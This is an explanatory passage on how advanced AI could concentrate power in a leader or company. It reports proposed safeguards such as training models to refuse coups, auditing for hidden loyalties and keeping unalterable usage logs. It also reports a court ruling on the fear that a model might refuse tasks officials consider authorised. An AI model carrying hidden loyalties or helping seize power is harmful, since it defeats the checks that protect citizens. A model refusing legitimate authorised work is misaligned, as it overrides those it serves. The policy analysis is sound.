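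The last danger makes a long lead look less attractive. If one American company or government project were two years ahead of everyone, nobody else would have AI good enough to detect or resist its misuse. Competition at home pushes companies to cut corners on safety, but it also lets each company check what its rivals' models are doing. A single national project would reduce the pressure to rush but give a few people more power.

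None of this is possible with today's AI alone. Armies still need people to drive, repair and guard things, and a president who ordered a coup tomorrow would need thousands of them. The danger would arise once AI could do much of that work, but that prospect also makes a lead in AI seem so valuable. Anyone who expects AI to transform military power by 2028 can't easily dismiss the possibility that it will also transform power at home.

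Supporters of a democratic lead can fairly argue that even a weakened democracy would be a better leader than China, whose leaders already face few checks. This is persuasive as long as the democracy keeps enough of its checks to recover. If it lost them for good, an unaccountable government would hold about three quarters of the world's compute, and the remaining democracies would have little power to resist it.

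### Safeguards against misuse by leaders

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train their models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order, and let outside auditors search for hidden loyalties. They want several groups to have access to the most capable AI, so that neither a chief executive nor a president can monopolise it. For governments, they propose clear rules on legitimate use, closer oversight and more than one supplier for the armed forces. Legislatures and courts could use their own AI to examine how the executive branch uses its systems.

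The first safeguard, training models to disobey illegal orders, may conflict with the appeals court's ruling on Anthropic. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the court thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would redesign Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. A model trained to disobey illegal orders would refuse some tasks that the officials giving the orders would presumably consider authorised. The court did not consider refusals of illegal orders, and a judge might well treat them differently. But a cautious company might leave the safeguard out of its military models to avoid the risk of exclusion.

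Congress could remove that doubt by requiring military AI to refuse clearly illegal orders, as soldiers must. Someone would still have to define "clearly illegal" precisely enough for a model to apply it in seconds, and a mistaken refusal in battle could get people killed. An easier first step would be to require every military and police AI system to keep a log that its users cannot alter and that a committee of Congress, including members of the opposition, can inspect. Officials could still give an unlawful order, but it would be much harder to hide.

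It is risky to secure the lead in AI first and write such laws afterwards. Once a president has AI that makes him less dependent on other people, he has little reason to sign limits on his own power, and the legislature may have less power to insist on them.
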